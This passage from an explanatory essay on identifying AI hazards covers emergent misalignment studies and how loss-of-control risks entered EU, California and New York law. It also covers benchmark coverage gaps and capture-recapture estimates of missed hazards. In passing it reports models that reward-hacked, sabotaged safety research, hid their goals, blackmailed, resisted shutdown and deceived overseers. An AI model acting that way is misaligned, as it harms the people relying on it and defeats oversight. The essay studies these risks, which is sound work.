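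*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports another difficulty for the persona account. Some of the paper's fine-tuned models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) treats the question as open because supporters of each explanation have used different models, data and training methods. In the paper's tests of eight models and 13 datasets, models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. For example, some might deceive people more, while others gave more dangerous advice.

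### What a causal model can supply

One could classify emergent misalignment as goal misgeneralisation, since the models learned something broader than the examples required. But before 2025 that category would not have led a tester to ask a coding model about its wishes or a user's marriage. The causal chains known then concerned models that pursue a score, a task or a hidden goal. Betley and colleagues' models did what their training examples showed, and the misalignment appeared in conversations where they gained nothing by threatening humans.

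Analysts can use a causal model to derive hazards from its assumptions, even when those hazards have no precedent. In 2008, Omohundro described resistance to shutdown when no system was capable of it, and an analyst could not have derived it from laws and accident reports alone. Like other failure analyses, however, this method cannot identify hazards that arise from mechanisms nobody has modelled.

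Researchers can use a known mechanism to look for further hazards. Anthropic did this in a study that IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* dates to November 2025. Evans explains that the researchers wanted to know whether emergent misalignment could arise in realistic training, so they let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks. The model then tried to sabotage safety research, and the same model hid its real goal from users.

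The company with the invoice agent could apply the same reasoning if it fine-tuned the agent on old payment records in which hurried staff had marked many non-matching invoices as matched. The agent would probably learn to do this too, and might also become less honest with suppliers. This wider effect may well be small, because Wang and colleagues found that data written by people caused broad misalignment only in limited circumstances. The company could easily check for it by asking the agent, before and after the training, some questions unrelated to invoices.

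## How loss of control entered legal texts

Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would resist being shut down. But when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it included no rules for general-purpose models, the kind on which companies now build agents. Lawmakers added such rules late in the negotiations, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. When the Act became law in 2024, it mentioned human control over these models and the possibility that they could copy themselves.

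### Recital 110

Both hazards appear in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, a non-binding recital of the Act. It lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified", and much of the list comes from documents that governments issued in 2023.

In July 2023, several AI companies agreed to the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to test their most powerful new models for, among other things, the capacity to "make copies of themselves". The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, released in October, repeats this item and adds the training of other models. A few days later, 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England and warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in *The Bletchley Declaration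 by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government.

Recital 110 contains the Bletchley phrase and the G7 item word for word. The White House document refers to weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use", but the G7 text and the recital both mistakenly omit the comma after "design". This leaves little doubt that EU lawmakers copied the list rather than deriving it from existing duties.

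The link from research to the 2023 documents is harder to prove, because none of them cites a study. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*, a news report from the time, treated the G7 text as a tacit endorsement of a controversial view among technologists that AI may threaten humanity's existence. It also mentioned the Alignment Research Center, an American organisation known for testing how well advanced models are aligned with human values. The phrase "alignment with human intent" is researchers' vocabulary, not a traditional term of product safety law.

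The recital gives testers little guidance, because "issues of control" could mean a missing stop button or a model that works around one. The binding duty, in Article 55, requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to such models. The article doesn't mention either hazard.

### The Code's two tracks

A code of practice supplied the detail in July 2025. The Commission had appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including people who study how AI systems fail. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who had co-written a paper in February 2025 on the catastrophic risks of superintelligent agents.

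The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to identify systemic risks in two ways, through an open search and from a fixed list of four risks.

In the open search, the developer first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer must take account of serious incidents and near misses. The developer then analyses the nature of each risk and where it might come from, and decides which risks are systemic.

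The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text with a statement from the experts who led the drafting, shows three groups of possible sources:

- 14 capabilities, or things the model can do, such as planning far ahead, evading human oversight and knowing when someone is evaluating it
- 10 propensities, or things it tends to do, such as hallucinating, colluding with other AI systems and resisting changes to its goals
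- 13 affordances and other conditions, such as access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users

Suppose thousands of companies use the same model to pay their invoices. A developer could identify a risk to economic security by combining a propensity (unreliable performance) with two conditions (access to bank interfaces and many business users). But the Code counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. Weaker models also misread invoices, so this risk might fail the first criterion. A risk that depended on the model's skill at hiding its mistakes from auditors would be more likely to stay on the list.

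The fixed list contains four risks that the developer must always assess, whatever the open search finds. They mix harms, hazards and mechanisms.

| Specified risk | Harm or hazard | Mechanisms named |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Harm: attacks or accidents | The model makes weapons easier to develop or obtain, or increases their impact |
| Loss of control | Hazard: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Misalignment, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to goal modification, power-seeking, and creating or improving AI models autonomously |
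| Cyber offence | Harm: large-scale, sophisticated attacks | The model finds vulnerabilities, writes exploits or lets attackers operate at scale |
| Harmful manipulation | Harm: distorted beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers | Persuasion, deception and personalised targeting |

Loss of control is the only entry that does not name a harm. The official definition is "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and people could lose that ability for an hour without anyone getting hurt. A developer therefore has to work out what the model might do next. For each risk, the Code requires the developer to write scenarios and model the pathways that could lead to it. This is a failure analysis that starts from the legal text.

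The mechanisms listed for weapons and cyberattacks mostly concern what people could do with a model, while those listed for loss of control concern what the model itself might do. AIR 2024 omits most of the loss-of-control mechanisms because it excluded developers' safety policies.

Two of the four causal chains behind the main misalignment hazards are easy to recognise in the Code. Resistance to goal modification and power-seeking come from the argument about instrumental goals. Deception and awareness of evaluation belong to deceptive alignment, and under another part of the Code, testers are to guard against "sandbagging", deliberate underperformance by a model on a test. Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation are harder to find. "Misalignment with human intent" covers both, but the listed sources include neither a score that rewards cheating nor training data that fits more than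 one goal.

An analyst using the Code would ask whether the invoice agent could mislead the finance manager about its work or keep running after the manager had switched it off. The earlier duty-derived list included neither hazard. The Code would not show that the agent's target for clearing invoices quickly might give it a reason to mislead the manager. The analyst would also have to mark both entries as borrowed, because the Code applies to the developer of the underlying model, not to a company that uses it.

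### Measuring the delay

The length of the delay depends on which hazard one follows and where one starts counting.

| Hazard | Earlier source | EU text that names it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot shut a system down | Omohundro, 2008 | Code of Practice, July 2025 | About 17 years |
| A model deceives the people who oversee it | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Code of Practice, July 2025 | About 6 years |
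| A model copies itself | White House commitments, July 2023 | Recital 110, June 2024 | 11 months |

The figure of seventeen years overstates how slow lawmakers were, because a law against resisting shutdown would have applied to no one in 2008. The last row counts only from the first government text, so it leaves out the years when only researchers knew of the hazard.

Still, the three rows suggest that most of the delay came before governments took up the subject. The wording reached EU law less than a year after the White House, the G7 and the Bletchley countries had written the hazards down. By comparison, American nuclear regulators took 13 years to turn WASH-1400's warning about power loss into a rule. An analyst deriving hazards from legal texts could therefore have found them a good deal sooner by also reading voluntary declarations, which have no legal force but appear earlier.

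A law can also mention a hazard before anyone has to act on it. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only from 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force.

### Whom the EU Code binds

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the full Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign.

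A company that provides a model with systemic risk must comply with Article 55 even if it does not sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign loses an easier way to prove compliance. It would have to persuade the regulator that its own list of risks was good enough, and recital 110 would be the nearest official support for including loss of control.

The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, so most signatories probably never have to use it. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most capable ones.

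This narrow scope makes practical sense because a small company could hardly carry out the full assessment, but it leaves a gap for agents. The Code's recitals restrict the chapter to models, although developers must consider the software and tools that others can foreseeably connect to them. Developers must also test a model under conditions that match its expected use, for instance by giving it similar tools. A developer who knows that customers use its model for payments should therefore test it with something like a bank interface, but nobody has to test it with the invoice agent's particular memory file and mailbox.

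### California and New York

California's governor approved the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it is now in force. The idea of loss of control as a hazard again came from experts. A legislative analysis of the bill refers to the governor's working group on AI, whose final report in June 2025 listed loss of control among the severe harms for which evidence was growing.

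Unlike the EU Code, SB 53 is compulsory. PolicyRisk's *SB 53* explains that the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and treats a developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers have heavier duties. A developer could stay below the compute threshold by training an equally capable model more efficiently.

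SB 53 refers to control in three places. One is the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025), one route to such an incident is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The developer has to consider this possibility before any incident occurs.

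The other two are in the list of "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) quotes one as "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count, so a developer would not have to report a result like those in Anthropic's blackmail experiments.

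Because the loss-of-control entry requires an injury, it covers harms rather than hazards. If an agent ignored a shutdown command for a day and hurt nobody, the entry would not apply. Nor would it apply to an attack on another company's servers, like the one OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, unless someone was injured. An earlier version of the bill was broader. According to another analysis from the California Legislature, late amendments limited some incident categories to events "that actually result in harm". This spares the state many trivial reports, but it also excludes many near misses from which analysts could learn how people lose control. The EU Code is better on this point, since its instructions to developers include using near misses when they look for risks.

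The deception entry is more useful as an early warning because it requires no injury. It is also the closest any of these laws comes to listing deceptive alignment as a reportable event. Its weakness is that the developer has to notice the deception first.

SB 53 does not list self-replication as an incident. The nearest entry covers unauthorised access to, or removal of, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A model that copied its own weights to another computer might fit this description, but only if death or injury followed. The EU Code's glossary explicitly includes removal by "the model itself" in its definition.

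New York's RAISE Act does not require incident reports until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and amended it the following March. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that the amendments align it with the California law, so the two laws should yield much the same control hazards.

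The two states differ more in how they handle reports. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or less if there is an imminent danger of death or injury. New York gives them 72 hours, according to CIO Dive. Like California, New York has two tiers of developers. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that all developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish and follow a safety framework. According to IRMI, a report in New York must also state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. This could help analysts learn about agents that developers use in their own research before releasing them.

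### What public benchmarks tested

A developer can have a duty to assess a hazard without having a good test for it. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues looked for this gap in *Bench-2-CoP* (August 2025), a month after the Code came out. They reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to find the benchmarks developers report most often. They chose five of these and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts. Together the six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

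The team then asked which of the Code's capabilities and propensities each question tests. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the team compared their labels with those from three language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most closely. It scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the team used it to label the whole collection.

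| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Misalignment with human intent or values | 813 |
| Goal-pursuing, resistance or power-seeking | 15 |
| Self-reasoning | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |

Across the six benchmarks, an average of 61.6% of each benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination. Each benchmark counts equally in this average, so the largest doesn't dominate, and a question can count towards several categories. The team also counted hallucination questions generously. Most come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, which the team included because a wrong answer to a factual question could be a hallucination, although it could equally be ignorance.

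Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the Code's four specified risks. Loss of control received 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total. Even this count is too high, because 813 of them are the misalignment questions, which mostly test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model could explain these theories correctly and still falsify a payment record. Excluding the misalignment questions leaves 31 on loss of control.

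The same grouping puts coverage of harmful manipulation at 88.2%, mainly because the team counted hallucination and bias as part of it. Only 642 questions concern a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The total also double-counts questions that appear in more than one category. As with the Eticas crosswalk, the score depends heavily on what the researchers decided to match.

The zeros need a different caution, because the choice of benchmarks made them almost certain. All six benchmarks consist of questions with correct answers, and none lets a model act as an agent. To find out whether a model evades oversight, a tester has to give it a task, some tools and a supervisor, and then observe what it does.

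The choice of benchmarks widened the gaps in other ways. Prandi and colleagues left out benchmarks of coding accuracy and mathematical skill because these have little direct relevance to safety. The six they chose don't include SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs and is much closer to an agent's work. They also don't include SecureBio, a test of dangerous biological knowledge, although the team's own table shows that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. Leaving out SecureBio helps explain why the team found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities.

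Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also commission specialised tests, often confidential, from groups such as METR and Apollo Research, but object that these tests are not part of any standard public way of holding developers to account. The objection is fair from the point of view of a regulator or customer, who cannot check results they never see, but it doesn't show that the hazards go untested.

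Some relevant tests were already public when *Bench-2-CoP* appeared. Anthropic had published its blackmail experiments two months earlier, and researchers have since tested whether models interfere with a shutdown or sabotage an experiment they object to. None of this work repeats the count, so the zeros apply only to a selection of popular benchmarks in mid-2025. The later tests depend on a few elaborate scenarios, which are harder to standardise than exam questions.

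The choice of benchmark can affect how much assessment the Code requires. A developer may reduce its work on a new model by showing that the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. Among other things, it must show that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks, both of general ability and of the capabilities behind the risk in question. For loss of control, the developer would need a quick benchmark of abilities such as evading oversight or self-replication, and none of the six in the study could be used for this.

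## Using each list to find what the other leaves out

The EU's Code of Practice includes loss of control partly because people who study how AI systems fail helped write it. Engineers can learn from lawyers too, because some harms occur when a system works as its makers intended.

### Harms without a failure

Suppose a warehouse buys software that times its workers and plans their shifts. An engineer using FMEA would ask how the timing and planning could go wrong. If the software times everyone accurately and fills every shift, she finds no failure, although the workers may have lost their breaks and any say over their hours. Similarly, a bank's software can assess a loan application correctly and still leave the applicant with nobody to appeal to.

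Other harms depend on a right that does not appear in any diagram of the system. A model that reprints a novel without permission can infringe the author's copyright until the term expires, but not afterwards, even though the model has not changed. An analyst who starts from copyright law would find this hazard at once.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they checked the Eticas list against the twelve risk areas in NIST's generative AI profile, which include made-up facts, harmful bias and information about weapons. Their list completely missed only one area, intellectual property. They chose the profile because it is short, recent and organised by type of risk, and because they had no part in writing it.

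The Eticas team considers copyright and patents outside the scope of a system audit because of what an auditor can measure. Its list does include leaks of confidential business information. Leaving out copyright is reasonable, since a tester can measure how much of a novel a model reproduces but cannot tell from the output whether the publisher sold a licence. The list also includes discrimination, which testers can measure by comparing results for different groups, so the check doesn't show that people who test systems overlook rights in general. The check is also only indirect evidence about failure analysis, because the team built its list from audits of more than fifty systems, not with FMEA or STPA.

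Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, made a broader comparison of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. They sorted the risks into 60 categories for ethics and 56 for safety, and one of the two researchers labelled each paper from its title and abstract. Almost no safety papers discussed algorithms that manage workers, data collection without consent, or people's lack of recourse against automated decisions. The topics found almost only in safety papers included collusion between AI systems, agents that repeatedly improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer.

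Comparing ethics papers with safety papers is only a rough substitute for comparing hazard lists derived from duties with those derived from failure mechanisms. But it shows a similar division, since ethics papers focus more on what people are owed and safety papers on what a system might do. The two fields also share many concerns, including opaque models, poor benchmarks and malicious use.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom engage with each other's work. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers mention the other field, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of all papers as disengaged, meaning that they neither discuss the other field's positions in any depth nor combine its concerns with their own. A language model rated the papers, and the researchers checked 272 of the ratings. Their agreement with the model was only moderate at first and improved after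 they read its explanations, so the exact percentage is less certain than the general pattern. An analyst trained in one field may well have read little about the hazards studied in the other.

### Where the list of losses comes from

Supporters of STPA can reply that the method doesn't require anything to fail, because the analyst starts with losses. *E-LENS* (2025), which presents a method for checking AI systems against users' ethical requirements, gives "loss of fairness" as an example of a loss. Once fairness is on the list, the analyst has to look for every way the system could become unfair, including while it works as designed. This is a good reply, but somebody still has to think of fairness, copyright or redress at the start.

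One way to find losses is to ask who might be affected. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried this on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With suggestions from GPT-4o, they named 20 groups with an interest in the app, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. They listed 145 losses these groups could suffer and 1,159 hazards that could lead to those losses, then merged the hazards into 50. Among these were that users had no way to withdraw consent to the use of their data, and that the app might send hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. The team says they would not have anticipated the second hazard without the analysis. An analyst who considered only the hikers and the developers would have had less reason to think of it.

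A search this wide also produces many entries that hardly count as harms, such as a lack of personalised recommendations. Fifty hazards is five times the maximum that Leveson and Thomas advise for STPA, and Hong and colleagues worked out safeguards for only three of them. One of the three was the lack of a way to withdraw consent, which GPT-4o may well have suggested because its training data contained so much text about data protection law.

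*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin pump and software that generates images for film storyboards. It recommends drawing the list of losses from existing lists of harms, industry regulations and work with the communities affected. An engineer who follows this advice uses legal duties in the first step of her failure analysis.

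Their own examples show how easily a loss can be left out. The sepsis system's list includes patient privacy and refers to the regulation of medical data. The insulin pump's list covers injury, quality of life, efficiency and money, but not privacy, although a pump that tailors doses to a patient also has to use that patient's medical data. An analyst who checked both systems against data protection law would probably have included privacy for both.

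### One table for both lists

An analyst can combine the two methods in four steps:

1. Collect harms from laws, company rules and the people whom the system affects.
2. Collect failure mechanisms from a model of the system.
3. Link them in a table, with columns for the harm, the duty to prevent it, the hazard and the failure mechanism.
4. Look for empty cells and find out why they are empty.

The EU's Code of Practice also combines two sources, by requiring both an open search and a fixed list. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) gives a more detailed example from car engineering, combining STPA with the hazard analysis in the industry's safety standard. It concludes that the methods are complementary, but that transferring results from one to the other takes expertise in both, and that some of their terms and assumptions would have to change.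 A lawyer and an engineer would probably need to fill in the AI table together, because it also requires expertise in both fields.

Here are two rows for the invoice agent, invented for illustration:

| Harm | Duty | Hazard | Failure mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole traders from one ethnic group wait longer for their money | Non-discrimination, Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights | The agent holds back their valid invoices | *Empty* |
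| The company pays a bill that it has already settled | *Empty* | The agent's memory wrongly says that a supplier bills in two instalments | The agent generalised from one invoice |

The first row starts from a right, and *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) describes a tool for finding such entries. For each possible consequence of using an AI system, the assessor asks who would be affected and whether it involves a particular fundamental right, such as the right to non-discrimination in Article 21. A lawyer would have to say whether that right binds a private company in its dealings with suppliers, but the harm belongs in the table either way.

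Because the cell is empty, the engineer looks for a cause. She might notice that the agent compares the supplier's name on the invoice with the name on the purchase order. Many Arabic and Ukrainian names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. If the order says "Yusuf" and the invoice says "Youssef", the agent leaves the invoice for the finance staff, who may not look at it for two weeks. Nothing has failed, because the company told the agent to pay only when the documents match. The money may also arrive before the legal deadline, so the engineer would not find the problem by checking the late-payment rules.

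She now has a mechanism to test. She could give the agent pairs of invoices that differ only in the spelling of the supplier's name, one matching the order and one using another common spelling, and compare how long payment takes. If she had found no cause, she should have written down what she examined, because a later reader needs to know whether an empty cell means that somebody looked and found nothing or that nobody looked.

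Because the second row has an empty cell, the lawyer goes back to the legal texts. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so the wrong note might breach it if the supplier is a sole trader, but the note is probably not personal data if the supplier is a large company. The finance manager's payment rule does not require anyone to correct the note either, so this is a legal gap.

Some legal gaps don't need a new law. In this row, the company itself bears the loss, and the finance manager can deal with it by having someone compare new notes with the accounts every month. Legislators would have more reason to act if the same kind of failure hurt people outside the company.

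The table also helps the analyst notice when a safeguard for one row makes the problem in another row worse. For example, the finance manager might try to stop forged invoices by telling the agent to be stricter about names, but the traders in the first row would then wait longer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give an example from language models, where methods for reducing toxic language made models biased against marginalised groups. They suggest that ethics and safety researchers study such conflicts together, including who suffers from them.

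If the team has time for only some of the rows and ranks them by probability multiplied by severity, a rare but very serious violation of someone's rights could end up near the bottom. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that the Act implies ranking by severity first, because it treats some effects on fundamental rights as unacceptable however unlikely they are.

### Estimating what both lists missed

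A table with no empty cells can still lack whole rows. Biologists have a similar problem when they count animals they cannot see, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark them and release them, then later catch a second group and count how many are marked. If most of the second group are marked, the first catch probably included most of the population.

Let *n₁* be the number of animals in the first catch, *n₂* the number in the second, *m* the number caught both times, and *N* the unknown total. If the share of marked animals in the second catch is the same as in the whole population, then *m* / *n₂* = *n₁* / *N*. Rearranging this gives *N* = *n₁* × *n₂* / *m*.

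Software engineers adapted the method in the 1970s to estimate how many defects remain in a program. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), early users either planted defects for a tester to find or treated the defects one tester found as marked and counted how many a second tester found again. Later researchers applied the method to inspections, in which several people separately check the same document for mistakes.

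Hazard lists can take the place of the inspectors. Suppose a duty-derived list has 40 hazards, a failure-derived list has 50, and 20 appear on both. The estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. The two lists contain 70 different hazards between them, so about 30 remain unseen. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, show the same calculation as a table with one unknown cell. With the numbers from this example, it looks like this:

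| | On the failure-derived list | Not on the failure-derived list |
|---|---|---|
| On the duty-derived list | 20 | 20 |
| Not on the duty-derived list | 30 | 20 × 30 / 20 = 30 |

For small samples they recommend a corrected formula by Chapman, (*n₁* + 1) × (*n₂* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1. Here it gives a total of about 99, so the correction hardly matters. It matters more for the invoice agent, whose two lists had eight and nine hazards, with three in common. The simple formula gives a total of 24 hazards, ten more than the 14 already found. Chapman's formula gives 21.5, between seven and eight more.

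With so few entries, one decision about matching can greatly change the simple estimate of unseen hazards. The estimate would fall from ten to five if a reviewer decided that one more pair of entries described the same hazard, and rise to 21 if the reviewer rejected one of the three existing matches. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that ecologists are familiar with this problem because they sometimes misidentify animals. Hazards are harder to count than animals because an analyst can also split one hazard into several, as AIR 2024 does with harassment.

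The formula also assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a hazard's presence on one list makes it neither more nor less likely to be on the other. The next table shows what happens when this is false. In every row, the true number of hazards is 100, and the lists have 40 and 50 entries.

| How the analysts worked | Hazards on both lists | Different hazards found | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
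|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| From the same incident reports | 30 | 60 | 7 | 40 |
| In different specialisms | 10 | 80 | 120 | 20 |

Analysts who use the same sources find the same hazards, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high when analysts have different specialisms, because they look in different places and the overlap is small.

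Official records of deaths at work in Norway show how dependence can arise. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains that when the police and the labour inspectorate hear of a death, the doctor who examines the body is probably told too. A death on one register is then more likely to be on another, which makes the estimate of unrecorded deaths too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because the assumption of independence cannot be tested directly with two.

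The invoice agent's lists probably have both problems. Both lists include the hazard of an outsider's email steering the agent, but it reached the duty-derived list because regulators had borrowed it from engineers. If they had not, the lists would have had seven and nine entries with two in common, and the simple formula would give 17 or 18 unseen hazards instead of ten. But an engineer looking for wrong payments has little reason to ask how long the agent keeps personal data, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. Nobody can tell from the two lists which effect is larger.

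Giving people different roles does not always make them find different problems. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin had people inspect software requirements from three perspectives and found no significant difference in which defects each perspective covered. A lawyer and an engineer would probably differ more in what they find than those readers did, because they start from different documents instead of reading the same one in different ways.

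Even the better versions of the method need more than two lists. Briand and colleagues tested several versions on requirements documents that NASA professionals had inspected and that contained a known number of defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were usually too low. With four or five, the best versions had a typical error of 5% to 16%.

El Emam and Laitenberger reached a more encouraging result on a simpler question, whether the estimate leads to the right decision about inspecting a document again. In their simulations of two inspectors, Chapman's formula did better than the usual practice of never inspecting again. The estimate for the invoice agent is therefore a useful reason to look for more hazards, but the company should not rely on the number ten.

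To get a better estimate, a company could have several engineers and several lawyers each make a list without consulting each other, then estimate the technical and legal hazards separately. Briand and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which grouping defects in a similar way improved the estimates, because the defects within each group were about equally hard to find.

### What no reference list can reveal

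Capture-recapture estimates how many hazards are missing from both lists, but not which ones. The estimate also excludes any hazard that neither method could have found, such as emergent misalignment before 2025. Two lists from 2024 could have matched perfectly, giving an estimate of zero missing hazards, even though both lacked emergent misalignment.

Coverage studies have the same limit. A researcher counts how many entries on a reference list also appear on the list under study and reports a percentage. If the reference list omits a hazard, leaving that hazard off the list under study does not lower the score. For example, two lists that cover all twelve areas in NIST's profile would both score 100% even if only one of them included agents, because the profile has no area for agents. A coverage score therefore means little without the name and date of the reference list.

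A longer reference list helps only if the people who wrote it looked for hazards in new places. People who write hazard lists read one another's work, so a hazard that one group overlooks may be missing from many lists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew on both ethics and safety, a broader range than most reference lists cover. But they built their categories from the papers they were comparing, so a risk that neither field had written about would have no category.

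Accident records are a useful addition because they can include hazards that nobody thought of beforehand. But a harm is recorded only if somebody notices it, connects it to the system and reports it. A trader who gets her money two weeks late because of how she spells her name would probably not know that an AI agent was involved.
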